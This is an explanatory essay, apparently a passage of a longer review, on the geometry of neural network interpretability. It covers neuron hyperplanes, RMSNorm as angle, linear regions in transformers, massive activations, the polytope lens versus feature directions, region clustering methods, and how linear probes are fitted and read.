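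Changing 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, so they predicted text much less well. Doubling Qwen's perplexity took a change to 5%. To match the damage from changing 1% of these neurons, Kong and colleagues had to change about 35% of the most ordinary neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

Changing the unusual neurons also sharply lowered accuracy on grammar tests, while the matched change to ordinary neurons mostly did not. On eight general benchmarks, however, Llama's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points when the unusual neurons were changed and 11 when the ordinary ones were.

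Setting the gate reading to zero switches off the whole unit. This can have a large effect even though Swish never goes below −0.278, because Swish's output multiplies the linear reading, which can be large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models use the negative side, but it doesn't show that they use distance from the gate's hyperplane, because it removes the reading's sign and size together.

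### Normalisation replaces distance with angle

The most common normalisation steps are RMSNorm and LayerNorm. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm moves a vector x straight towards or away from the origin until its length is √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A learned gain then multiplies each coordinate. We can absorb the gain into the weights of the neurons that read the result, so that a neuron with weight vector w and bias b computes

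z = w·(√d x/‖x‖) + b = √d ‖w‖ cos θ + b

where θ is the angle between x and w. The length of x has dropped out. The neuron's boundary is where z = 0, which means

cos θ = −b/(√d ‖w‖)

This is the set of all vectors at a fixed angle to w. In three dimensions it is a cone with its tip at the origin, and in the plane it is a pair of rays. If |b| > √d‖w‖, no angle satisfies the equation, so the neuron never switches.

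Suppose we apply RMSNorm to the inputs of the example network before its first neuron, 3x + 4y − 5. The neuron is then active for every input within θ of the direction (3, 4), where cos θ = 5/(5√2), so θ is 45°. The boundary consists of the rays from the origin through (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4), the two points where the original line crosses the circle of radius √2. The input (3, 1) is at about 35° to the weight vector, so it activates the neuron. The input (0.3, 0.1) has the same direction, so it also activates the neuron, even though it is on the inactive side of the original line.

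Without a bias, the condition is cos θ = 0, so the boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to w, and dividing z by √d‖w‖ gives cos θ. This case is common because many open models use linear layers without biases (Golden, 2025, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*). The distance from x to the hyperplane is ‖x‖ |cos θ|, so (3, 1) and (30, 10) give the same z even though (30, 10) is ten times as far from the boundary.

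We can still calculate the distance from x to the boundary in the residual stream if we know ‖x‖. When the angle between x and the nearest part of the boundary is less than 90°, the distance is ‖x‖ times the sine of that angle. For x = (3, 1), the angle is about 10.3° and the distance is √10 × sin 10.3° ≈ 0.57.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes as removing the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1). The same formula then applies to what is left of x and w, so adding the same number to every coordinate of x has no effect. LayerNorm often has a learned bias, which can turn a neuron's flat boundary into a cone even if the neuron itself has no bias.

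These results are exact, apart from a tiny constant that real models add to avoid dividing by zero. But they describe a boundary only in the residual stream just before the neuron's block. A block's update doesn't depend on the length of the vector it receives, so adding the update turns a short vector more than a long one. Length therefore affects the direction of the vector that later blocks receive. Normalisation also prevents a transformer from being affine on a region with a fixed activation pattern, even if it uses ReLU.

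### Attention mixes and moves

For each token, an attention head assigns positive weights to that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1. The head multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix, takes the weighted average of the results, and multiplies that average by another matrix. If the weights are held fixed, the output is a linear function of the token vectors.

Golden extends this idea to a whole model by freezing the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at their values for one input. The remaining operations are linear, so one matrix per token reproduces the model's final vector. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the relative error was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic.

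Unlike the linear map in a ReLU region, this one is valid only at the chosen input. For example, the gate in Swish is 0.731 at z = 1, so freezing it gives the linear function 0.731z. This function matches Swish at z = 1, but at z = 2 it gives 1.46 instead of 1.76. Its slope is also wrong at z = 1, where it is 0.731 instead of 0.93. We therefore can't use the frozen matrix as the gradient in the local distance estimate.

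Exactness at one point is also a weak property, because for any non-zero vector and any target vector, some matrix maps the first to the second. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights. For a prompt about a bridge out of Marin, the matrices had only a few important directions, many of which corresponded to tokens related to bridges and the local area. This finding comes from particular prompts and does not follow from the algebra.

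When the input changes, the attention weights change too. They come from a softmax over scores, and each score is a dot product of two vectors computed from the tokens. With only two tokens, the weighted average is

σ(s)v₁ + (1 − σ(s))v₂

where s is the difference between their scores and the v's are their transformed vectors. As the input moves, σ(s) changes smoothly, so there is no region where attention is exactly affine and no sharp edge where one formula takes over from another.

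Attention retains some exact geometric structure. *Laguerre Geometry* cites a 2026 result by Su and Liu that, for a fixed set of keys (the vectors that attention compares with the current token), the regions where each key has the highest score form a power diagram. But the diagram shows only which token gets the most weight, and the other tokens still contribute to the average.

### How far the region picture extends

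*Laguerre Geometry* tries to recover linear regions for transformers. Its exact theorem covers a model that reads a single token, has piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, and has no normalisation. With only one token, softmax always gives it a weight of 1, so attention is linear. The MLPs are piecewise affine, and adding the residual stream preserves this, so the whole model divides its input space into linear regions.

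For GELU and SwiGLU, the paper replaces each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it. It calls the resulting regions "ε-effective", meaning that the two models' outputs differ by less than ε on a chosen dataset. The paper shows that such an approximation exists for any ε, but it doesn't construct one for a real model or measure how large ε is, so we don't know how accurate a practical approximation would be.

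By a rough calculation, straight pieces 0.4 wide keep the error for a single Swish function below 0.01, and halving their width divides the error by four. Each neuron now has many boundaries instead of one, and reducing the error tolerance ε adds more boundaries and shrinks the regions. The regions therefore depend on the approximation as much as on the model, so there is no reason to treat the distance to a region's edge as meaningful.

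The bound also applies only to inputs in the dataset. If ε is small enough compared with the smallest logit gap, the approximation gives the same answers on those inputs, but it could behave differently on inputs between them.

The paper argues in a remark that RMSNorm keeps each vector in the regions that earlier computations created. That may be true of those regions, but the function inside them is no longer affine after RMSNorm.

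To handle several tokens, the paper separates what a token's vector would do alone from the shift that other tokens cause, and treats this shift as transport from one region to another. A method called Geometric Lens uses the same separation to interpret a hidden vector. From a chosen layer onwards, it makes each token attend only to itself, runs the rest of the model, and reads off the predicted token.

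The experiments tested this on prompts containing a claim that two cities have swapped names, followed by a question about a landmark in a third. The models usually answered with one of the two irrelevant cities. The table shows how often each method found the right city from the vector at layer 20, as a range over sets of prompts about Paris, London and Berlin.

| Model | Model's own answer | Logit Lens | Patchscopes | Geometric Lens |
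|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0–1% | 0–15% | 13–55% | 31–56% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3–19% | 7–52% | 9–39% | 25–61% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–3% | 1–32% | 3–41% | 6–50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–2% | 1–19% | 2–3% | 13–36% |

Logit Lens applies the output layer directly to the hidden vector, and Patchscopes inserts the vector into another prompt. Geometric Lens did best in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied with Patchscopes in the other. This suggests that cutting off the context can reveal information that doesn't appear in the final answer. The comparisons don't test the region theory, because Geometric Lens runs the model's remaining layers and doesn't require locating any region's boundary. None of the four models meets the conditions of the exact theorem.

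### Massive activations and region migration

Even without linear regions, a token's vector can be close to or far from the neuron boundaries. A transformer's residual stream often contains a few massive activations, orders of magnitude larger than the other coordinates. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* argues that these activations push vectors away from neuron boundaries and so cause region migration, the late fall in local complexity that Humayun and colleagues found.

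The argument starts with the distance formula for one neuron. If one coordinate x_k is much larger than the rest, w·x + b is roughly w_k x_k, and the distance from the hyperplane grows in proportion to x_k. The paper makes this precise by assuming that the vector of the other coordinates has length below η|x_k|, and that |w_k| is more than η times the length of the vector of the neuron's other weights.

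The second-layer neuron of the example network has weights (1, −4, 1) and bias −3. If the second activation is the massive one and η is 0.1, a value above 11.8 guarantees that the activation vector is more than 10 units from the neuron's hyperplane.

Another theorem extends the guarantee to every layer of a ReLU network with residual connections. A small change to the input can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α in each layer, where α is the largest factor by which any weight matrix stretches a vector, so the required activation grows accordingly. If α is 1, the guarantee for the twelfth layer has to allow for a change 2,048 times as large as the original.

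The theorem is exact, but its conditions are hard to meet because they apply to every neuron. If weight vectors with 1,000 coordinates point in random directions, a typical coordinate is about 3% of the vector's length. The massive activation would then have to be about 30 times as large as all the other activations combined for a typical neuron, and larger still for neurons with smaller weights on it. Local complexity could fall even if these conditions aren't met, because that only requires most boundaries to be farther away.

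The main experiment set the largest activations to zero in three trained transformers: ViT Tiny (an image classifier), a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia 160M (a general language model). As a control, it set the same number of randomly chosen activations to zero. Consistency is the percentage of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Local complexity |
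|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | largest 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT | none | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| GPT | largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| GPT | random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

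Removing the massive activations raised local complexity in all three models, by about 30% in ViT Tiny and Pythia, and nearly fourfold in the GPT. In a residual ReLU network trained on MNIST, setting the largest activation to zero before the last layer raised the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

Removing random coordinates is a weak control, however, because they are usually small and removing a few hardly moves the vector, whereas removing the largest ones moves it far and badly damages accuracy. A fairer control would move the vector just as far in a random direction. If that raised local complexity as much, the effect would have little to do with massive activations in particular.

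The paper also tracked Pythia 1.4B through training. Local complexity fell and resistance to attacks rose at about the same time as the massive activations appeared. This fits the proposed explanation, but the three changes may share another cause.

The paper acknowledges that its theory leaves out attention and normalisation. Normalisation changes the mechanism because RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d (before the gain), so a massive activation can't push the normalised vector arbitrarily far from a neuron's hyperplane. But it can lengthen the residual stream vector x before normalisation. A change of a given size then turns x through a smaller angle, and the distance from x to a boundary, ‖x‖ times the sine of its angle to that boundary, grows with ‖x‖. This could explain why massive activations and low local complexity occur together in transformers with LayerNorm, where the paper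 also found region migration.

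## Regions or directions as the units of interpretation

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained network by breaking its activations into features, parts that each stand for something recognisable, such as fur or the French language. Most treat a feature as a direction in activation space and measure how strongly it is present by how far the activation vector extends in that direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using groups of neighbouring linear regions as the unit instead. They argue that lengthening an activation vector can move it across neuron boundaries, so that later layers process it differently even though its direction is the same.

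### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A single neuron would be a simpler unit than a region or a direction, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) that responds to dog noses and metal poles. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI language model, responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

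The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates it in small ReLU networks trained on sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. With more features than dimensions, the feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so the presence of one feature changes the readings for others, an effect called interference.

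Suppose five features share a plane, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The nonzero readings for the four absent features are interference. A ReLU neuron for each feature, with the feature's direction as its weights and a bias of −0.31, removes this interference. Feature 1's neuron outputs 0.69 and the other four output 0.

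This stops working if feature 1 is absent but both its neighbours are present at strength 1. Their interference adds to 0.62, so feature 1's neuron wrongly outputs 0.31. This is why superposition suits sparse features, which rarely occur together. The same error happens if just one neighbour is present at strength 2. The activation vector still points in the neighbour's direction but is now long enough to cross the boundary of feature 1's neuron.

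Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that they can arise incidentally, from noise or from training that encourages sparse activations.

Interference can also be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When the compressed layer had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them.

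They explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the size of the weights each arrangement needs. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of features. If the features are correlated enough to fit in m dimensions, a network can reconstruct them by projecting onto those dimensions, and the squared weights then sum to only m. The trained networks could combine the two methods, using ReLU to suppress the remaining harmful interference.

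Helpful interference between features matters to whether regions or directions are the units of interpretation, because a network does not need a boundary between two features that interfere helpfully. It also complicates the case for directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues that treating directions as independent loses information about how the features are arranged.

### When length changes meaning

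If a network had no activation functions and no biases, doubling a layer's activation vector would double every later value and change nothing else. In the example network, the first layer's activations at (3, 1) are (8, 2, 1). If we multiply them all by k, the pre-activation of the second-layer neuron becomes

u = 8k − 4 × 2k + k − 3 = k − 3

This neuron is inactive at k = 1 and switches on when k exceeds 3, although the direction of the activation vector never changes.

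Black and colleagues also scaled up hidden activations in InceptionV1, which made the network classify a picture of a cougar as a cheetah. They acknowledge that mistaking one class for a closely related one supports interpreting directions. But they object that a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths, and that the directions account doesn't specify this range.

The polytope lens divides a chosen layer's activation space into linear regions according to the on/off states of all the neurons from that layer to the output. Within one region, the rest of the network is a single affine function, so a given step has the same effect wherever it starts. Two neighbouring regions differ in the state of one neuron, so they should transform activations in similar ways unless that neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group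 of nearby regions with similar transformations. The example network is too small for this to work well, since switching one neuron at x = 1 changes the gradient of u from (3, 3) to (−1, 3).

Multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its direction, but it can change its linear region if the network has biases. In a ReLU network without biases, it multiplies every pre-activation by the same number, so none changes sign. Each linear region is therefore a cone made of whole rays from the origin, which makes it a set of directions.

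Normalisation has a similar effect in transformers, because it stops a block's update from depending on the length of the residual stream vector. Length would also be a poor signal for any one feature, since it depends on every feature present. These are both reasons to use directions as the units of interpretation. But if one feature grows while the others stay the same, the vector's direction changes, and the normalised vector can still cross a boundary. Regions therefore still matter in a transformer, though mostly as sets of directions.

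A supporter of directions can also accept that networks are nonlinear. Directions could have stable meanings in every layer, while the neurons in between turn one set of meaningful directions into another. To refute this, we would need to find directions whose meaning changes with the length of the activation vector, within the range of lengths the network actually produces, and not just show that neurons switch on and off.

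### Testing the polytope lens

Black and colleagues made three predictions and tested them on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning.
- Neuron boundaries are denser between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.
- When an activation vector grows or shrinks, the predicted class tends to change where boundaries are dense.

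#### Do regions have one meaning?

Grouping nearby activation vectors with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, produced clusters, most of which had one recognisable meaning. In InceptionV1, some contained particular types of animal, and in GPT-2, some contained DNA sequences or specific emotional states. Clustering the activation patterns also produced meaningful groups, including one for decimal points in numbers and another for references to figures and tables.

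This is weak evidence for regions in particular. Networks usually treat very similar activations in similar ways, so we should expect small clusters to have one meaning whether or not neuron boundaries matter. Black and colleagues themselves expect any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations to give the same result. Each pattern confines the activations to a small part of the space, so similar patterns usually come from nearby activations and are not independent evidence. A direct test would take a polysemantic direction, such as the neuron for dog noses and metal poles, and check whether each meaning has its own regions along it.

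They also looked for meaningful directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a non-negative weighted sum of a few fixed directions. In layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, they found 64 directions and checked which clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with each. Most of the directions appeared to have one meaning, as did directions found in the same way in InceptionV1, even though individual neurons were polysemantic.

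This result supports the directions account about as well as the clusters support the regions account. It is also limited because the check covered only the activations most closely aligned with each direction, and a direction could have other meanings among weaker activations.

#### Are boundaries denser between classes?

To measure boundary density between two activation vectors, Black and colleagues counted the neurons whose on/off states differed and divided by the Euclidean distance:

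density = (number of differing entries in the two activation patterns) / (distance between the two vectors)

In the input plane of the example network, the patterns at (3, 1) and (0, 0) differ in two neurons, and the points are √10 ≈ 3.16 units apart, so the density is 0.63. The measure misses any boundary that the path crosses twice. Between (0, −2) and (0.5, 1.8), for example, it gives 0.26 because it counts only the boundary of z₁. Also counting both crossings of the boundary of u would give 0.78.

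In InceptionV1, density was slightly lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference grew in layers closer to the output and was absent in an untrained network. Black and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to lines and curves, which can differ greatly between two pictures of dogs, while later layers respond to features most dogs share. The very small p-value (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶) indicates that the difference probably isn't zero, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

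Geometry alone could produce a small difference of this kind. Suppose many boundaries pass through or near the origin in random orientations. The number of boundaries separating two vectors is then roughly proportional to the angle between them. For vectors of equal length, distance grows more slowly than the angle, so the number of boundaries per unit distance rises with the angle and is about 6% higher at 90 degrees than at 60. If images of different classes produce vectors at wider angles, the density between them will be higher even if training has not concentrated boundaries between classes.

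Comparing with the untrained network doesn't rule this out, because its activations for different images converged in later layers, leaving little difference in angle to compare. Black and colleagues also measured local density along curved paths between activations, which avoids most of this problem. They report a similar pattern, but call the trend along one example path relatively weak and the evidence tentative.

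#### Do dense boundaries mark changes of class?

The last prediction had the least support. When Black and colleagues scaled activation vectors from one of InceptionV1's earlier layers, boundary density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector. Density fell at greater lengths, even though the predicted class often changed at those lengths. They concluded that boundaries mark at most the shortest length at which a direction keeps its meaning. The peak also appeared for random noise directions, so it doesn't depend on a direction having a meaning.

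We would expect boundaries to become sparse farther out. If we multiply an activation vector h by k, a neuron in the next layer has the pre-activation k(w·h) + b. Unless this is zero for every k, it is zero for at most one, so the neuron can switch at most once along the ray. Deeper neurons can switch more often, but the ray eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves, as in Hein and colleagues' proof about confidence.

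The predicted class can change without any neuron switching. In the three-class example from the section on class boundaries, A wins at h = (3, 1). If we multiply h by k, the logits of A, B and C become 6k, 3k + 1 and 9k − 6, so C overtakes A when k exceeds 2. The logits are affine throughout, and the class changes inside a single linear region. Class boundaries can be in different places from the neuron boundaries that the prediction used as a guide to them.

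### Why regions are hard to combine

An advantage of directions is that we can combine them. A "dog" direction and a "beach" direction can together describe a picture of a dog on a beach, and we can reuse both for other pictures. Clustering gives the picture only one label. If 20 features can each be present or absent independently, 20 directions are enough to describe every combination, but there are over a million combinations, and each might need its own region.

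Black and colleagues accept this criticism. They note that N clusters are equivalent to N directions of which only one can be active at a time, and they call this clearly not optimal. But they argue that different combinations of features can have different effects on the neurons. In the earlier example with five features, neither neighbour of feature 1 could switch on feature 1's neuron by itself at strength 1, but both together did. To predict such effects, we need to know how the whole combination interferes, so a list of directions isn't a complete explanation.

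The paper suggests looking for reusable components in the activation patterns instead of sorting the patterns into clusters. Each feature could then correspond to a set of neurons that tend to switch together. Identifying these sets would be simple if they didn't overlap, but interference makes overlap likely. The paper doesn't demonstrate a method for doing this.

### How large is a meaningful region?

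Individual linear regions are far too small to serve as features, even in a tiny transformer. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer model with 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, a task with only nine meaningful tokens. Each layer had 256 ReLU neurons. McCann recorded the activation patterns for 220,738 samples.

| Layer | Distinct patterns | Samples per pattern, on average |
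|---|---|---|
| First | 67,313 | 3.3 |
| Second | 145,834 | 1.5 |

In the second layer, at least 70,930 patterns must have occurred exactly once. If fewer had, and every other pattern had occurred at least twice, the total would exceed the number of samples. We can't learn what a pattern means from one example, so an interpretation based on regions has to group regions together. The model has no biases, so its regions are cones, and differences in the length of the input vector don't explain the large number of patterns.

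In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found evidence of much larger regions. They took the residual stream vectors at the last token of two prompts, after the first layer, and moved in a straight line from one to the other. At each of 50 points along the line, they ran the rest of the model and measured how much its final vector had changed.

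Janiak and colleagues gradually moved a language model's activations from those for one prompt to those for another. Between a sentence ending in "was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, and then barely changed again. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", the output changed steadily. The researchers interpret the flat stretches as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. Jumps became sharper with training and in larger models, while the output of untrained models changed almost linearly. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

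In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, but the output usually jumped only once. This supports Black and colleagues' proposal to group many linear regions together. It also means that most individual neuron boundaries have little effect on the output, so the number of boundaries between two activations is a poor measure of how differently the model treats them.

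It is less clear that stable regions correspond to meanings. Among randomly chosen pairs of prompts, those with the most gradual changes consistently had the same last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while those with the sharpest jumps had different last tokens. After only one layer, then, the regions may mainly reflect the last token. Janiak and colleagues still found jumps, though smoother ones, when they repeated the experiment after the seventh layer of a larger Qwen2 model.

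### Regions fitted to the activations

Instead of grouping linear regions, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, find regions directly from where the activations lie. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers, treats residual stream vectors as samples from many bell-shaped clusters. Each cluster k has a centre, μₖ, and a matrix Wₖ containing ten directions in which its members vary. The method approximates a vector x in that cluster as

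x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where z contains the vector's ten local coordinates. The centre gives the region, and z gives the position within it. To assign a vector to a cluster, the method calculates how likely each cluster is to have produced it. This depends on the size of the cluster and on the vector's Mahalanobis distance from its centre, so a vector may belong to a wide cluster even if the centre of a narrow one is closer.

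Shafran and colleagues fitted models with 1,000 to 32,000 clusters to 100 million activation vectors from each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some clusters covered broad themes, such as film genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Themes often spanned several clusters. Of the 670 clusters they checked, 61% had at least one cluster with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

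They compared the mixture with sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. By their measure, 96% of the mixture's description of an activation was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the two percentages come from different tests. For sparse autoencoders, a language model judged whether each direction's written description fitted the text. For the mixture's local coordinates, people judged whether nearby examples had something in common that distant ones lacked.

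A benchmark of causal control provides a fairer comparison. It tests whether changing part of an activation changes one specific variable that the model computes, such as a city's continent or the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA uses the directions in which the data vary most. DBM and DAS are supervised, so they learn from examples of the variable being tested.

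| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Option position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
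| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Option position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture did better than sparse autoencoders on every task, though it also used a supervised step to select the relevant components. Shafran and colleagues repeated the Gemma tests using only the cluster centres. Accuracy stayed about the same for continent, language and country, but fell from 80% to 39% for option position. So regions were enough for the first three variables, but option position also required local directions.

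The centres also worked well for steering, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen topic. Shafran and colleagues moved a vector x part of the way towards a centre, to (1 − α)x + αμₖ. They scored the output on a combination of relevance to the topic and fluency. On Gemma, the median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders. On Llama, it was about a third higher overall, though the method did less well at layer 8. Telling the model the topic in the prompt worked better than either method. Part of the mixture's advantage may come from replacing some of the original vector, while the sparse autoencoder method only adds to it. This replacement could remove little context because the test prompt was just "I think that".

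These results support the idea that directions can have local meanings, but they don't confirm the polytope lens, because the clusters come from the distribution of the data and the method doesn't test where neurons switch.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* makes a related criticism, that such regions are empirical clusters without an exact geometric structure. It instead defines a concept as a cell of the output layer's power diagram. The concept "dog" is then the set of final hidden vectors for which "dog" is the top prediction, and a category such as "pet" is a union of cells. Cells are convex, so a hyperplane can separate any two of them, but categories are not always separable this way. For example, if the cells for "cat", "rock" and "dog" lie in that order along a line, no single point separates the pets from the rock.

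The paper tests this definition by checking how well a linear classifier separates animal words from plant words. Compared with a method based on the output weight vectors alone, using cells reduced the error from 12.1% to 11.1% in Phi-2 but raised it from 8.7% to 10.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The representation of each cell adds a coordinate, ‖c‖² − ν, to its centre c, where ν is the cell's weight. By the formulas for c and ν, this coordinate equals minus the token's output bias, so it is zero for every token in a model without output biases, which the paper says is the usual design. In such a model, the test can't show whether regions are better than vectors. The definition also leaves out any concept, such as sarcasm, that doesn't correspond to a particular set of next tokens.

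The strongest evidence for regions therefore comes from a method that combines them with directions and doesn't depend on neuron boundaries. To test whether the boundaries matter, we could compare pairs of activation vectors that have the same lengths and the same angle between them but are separated by different numbers of boundaries. If boundaries mark changes in meaning, pairs separated by more of them should differ more. If those pairs don't differ more, the clusters that Black and colleagues found probably reflect closeness alone.

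## Probes and sparse autoencoders as learned boundaries

The hyperplanes in the earlier sections all come from a network's own weights. Researchers also fit new hyperplanes in the network's activation space. A linear probe is a single hyperplane fitted to labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder is a layer of many hyperplanes, often thousands, fitted without labels. Both produce numbers that measure position relative to a boundary. Since the network doesn't compute these numbers, we need separate evidence about what they mean and whether the network relies on anything like them.

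### Fitting a probe

To build a linear probe for a concept, such as whether a statement is true, a researcher runs the model on examples with and without the concept and records the activation vector h at one layer for each. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and a bias b, and the probe's score for a new activation h is w·h + b. As with a neuron, dividing the score by ‖w‖ gives the signed distance of h from the hyperplane where the score is zero.

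Different fitting methods can choose quite different hyperplanes for the same examples. Suppose the activation vectors have two coordinates and we have eight labelled examples:

- with the concept: (10, 4), (2, 4), (6, 5), (6, 3)
- without it: (6, 0), (−2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1)

The simplest method is the difference of means. The two groups have means (6, 4) and (2, 0), so the difference is (4, 4) and the weight vector points in the direction (1, 1). The method ignores the spread within each group, which is much larger in the first coordinate (a variance of 8) than in the second (0.5).

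The whitened version, called Fisher's linear discriminant, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. Here that divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, giving (0.5, 8), or the direction (1, 16). *Don't Ask* (2026) uses the same division to stop high-variance coordinates from dominating a probe.

Logistic regression uses a sigmoid to turn scores into probabilities and chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. If a hyperplane can separate the groups, as here, the weights grow without limit unless a penalty limits their size. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction of the weights approaches that of the hyperplane with the widest margin. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points this out for separable classes with few examples. In the example, that direction is (1,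 4).

If we put each threshold halfway between the two means, the three probes give these signed distances for three new activations.

| Activation | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 1) | 4.95 | 0.97 | −0.50 |
| (9, 3) | 4.24 | 2.18 | 1.31 |
| (4, 4) | 1.41 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

Each method ranks the activations differently. The difference of means puts (12, 1) farthest onto the concept's side, while the whitened probe puts it on the other side. Logistic regression and the whitened probe classify all eight training examples correctly, but the difference of means leaves (2, 4) and (6, 0) exactly on its boundary, even though they have different labels.

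In real models, the amount of disagreement between methods varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means. For compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model, but for honesty in the Qwen model it was 0.80. The paper attributes the lower value to greater overlap between the groups, which caused the logistic regression boundary to rotate to classify as many examples as possible.

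The gap was much wider in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which fitted 150 probes across 25 tasks. The median cosine between the probes' weight vectors and a direction almost identical to the difference of means was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weight vectors also varied more than that direction did with the choice of training questions.

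### What the distance means

Researchers often read a probe's score as the degree to which a concept is present. For example, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent that interprets activations to read the sign as which side of the concept an activation is on, and the magnitude as how strongly it leans that way. But a large magnitude could also reflect confidence in the classification, or just a long activation vector.

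#### Length

A probe's score depends on the activation's length because w·h equals ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ, as *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) notes. Doubling the activation (4, 4) to (8, 8) increases its distance from the logistic boundary from 1.94 to 6.79 without changing its direction.

An activation's length seems to carry little information about most concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on activations rescaled to length 1 and found almost no loss of accuracy, while probes that received only the length did little better than chance. Length may also affect the model's predictions less than direction does. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), changing only the length of an activation at one layer altered the predictions about a tenth as much as changing only its direction. Length can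 still distort comparisons between individual probe scores, but rescaling the activations before fitting the probe prevents this.

#### Confidence

A logistic probe's probabilities depend on the scale of its weights as well as on distance from the decision boundary. When the training examples are separable, the penalty on the weights largely determines that scale.

Researchers therefore calibrate probes on separate examples, so that about 80% of the cases with a predicted probability of 80% are positive. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by fitting a second logistic regression to the raw scores of probes that classify statements as true, false or neither. According to the paper, the calibrated probabilities need not match the model's own degree of belief. They measure how often statements with a given score are true in the calibration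 set, and that proportion could differ in another set of statements.

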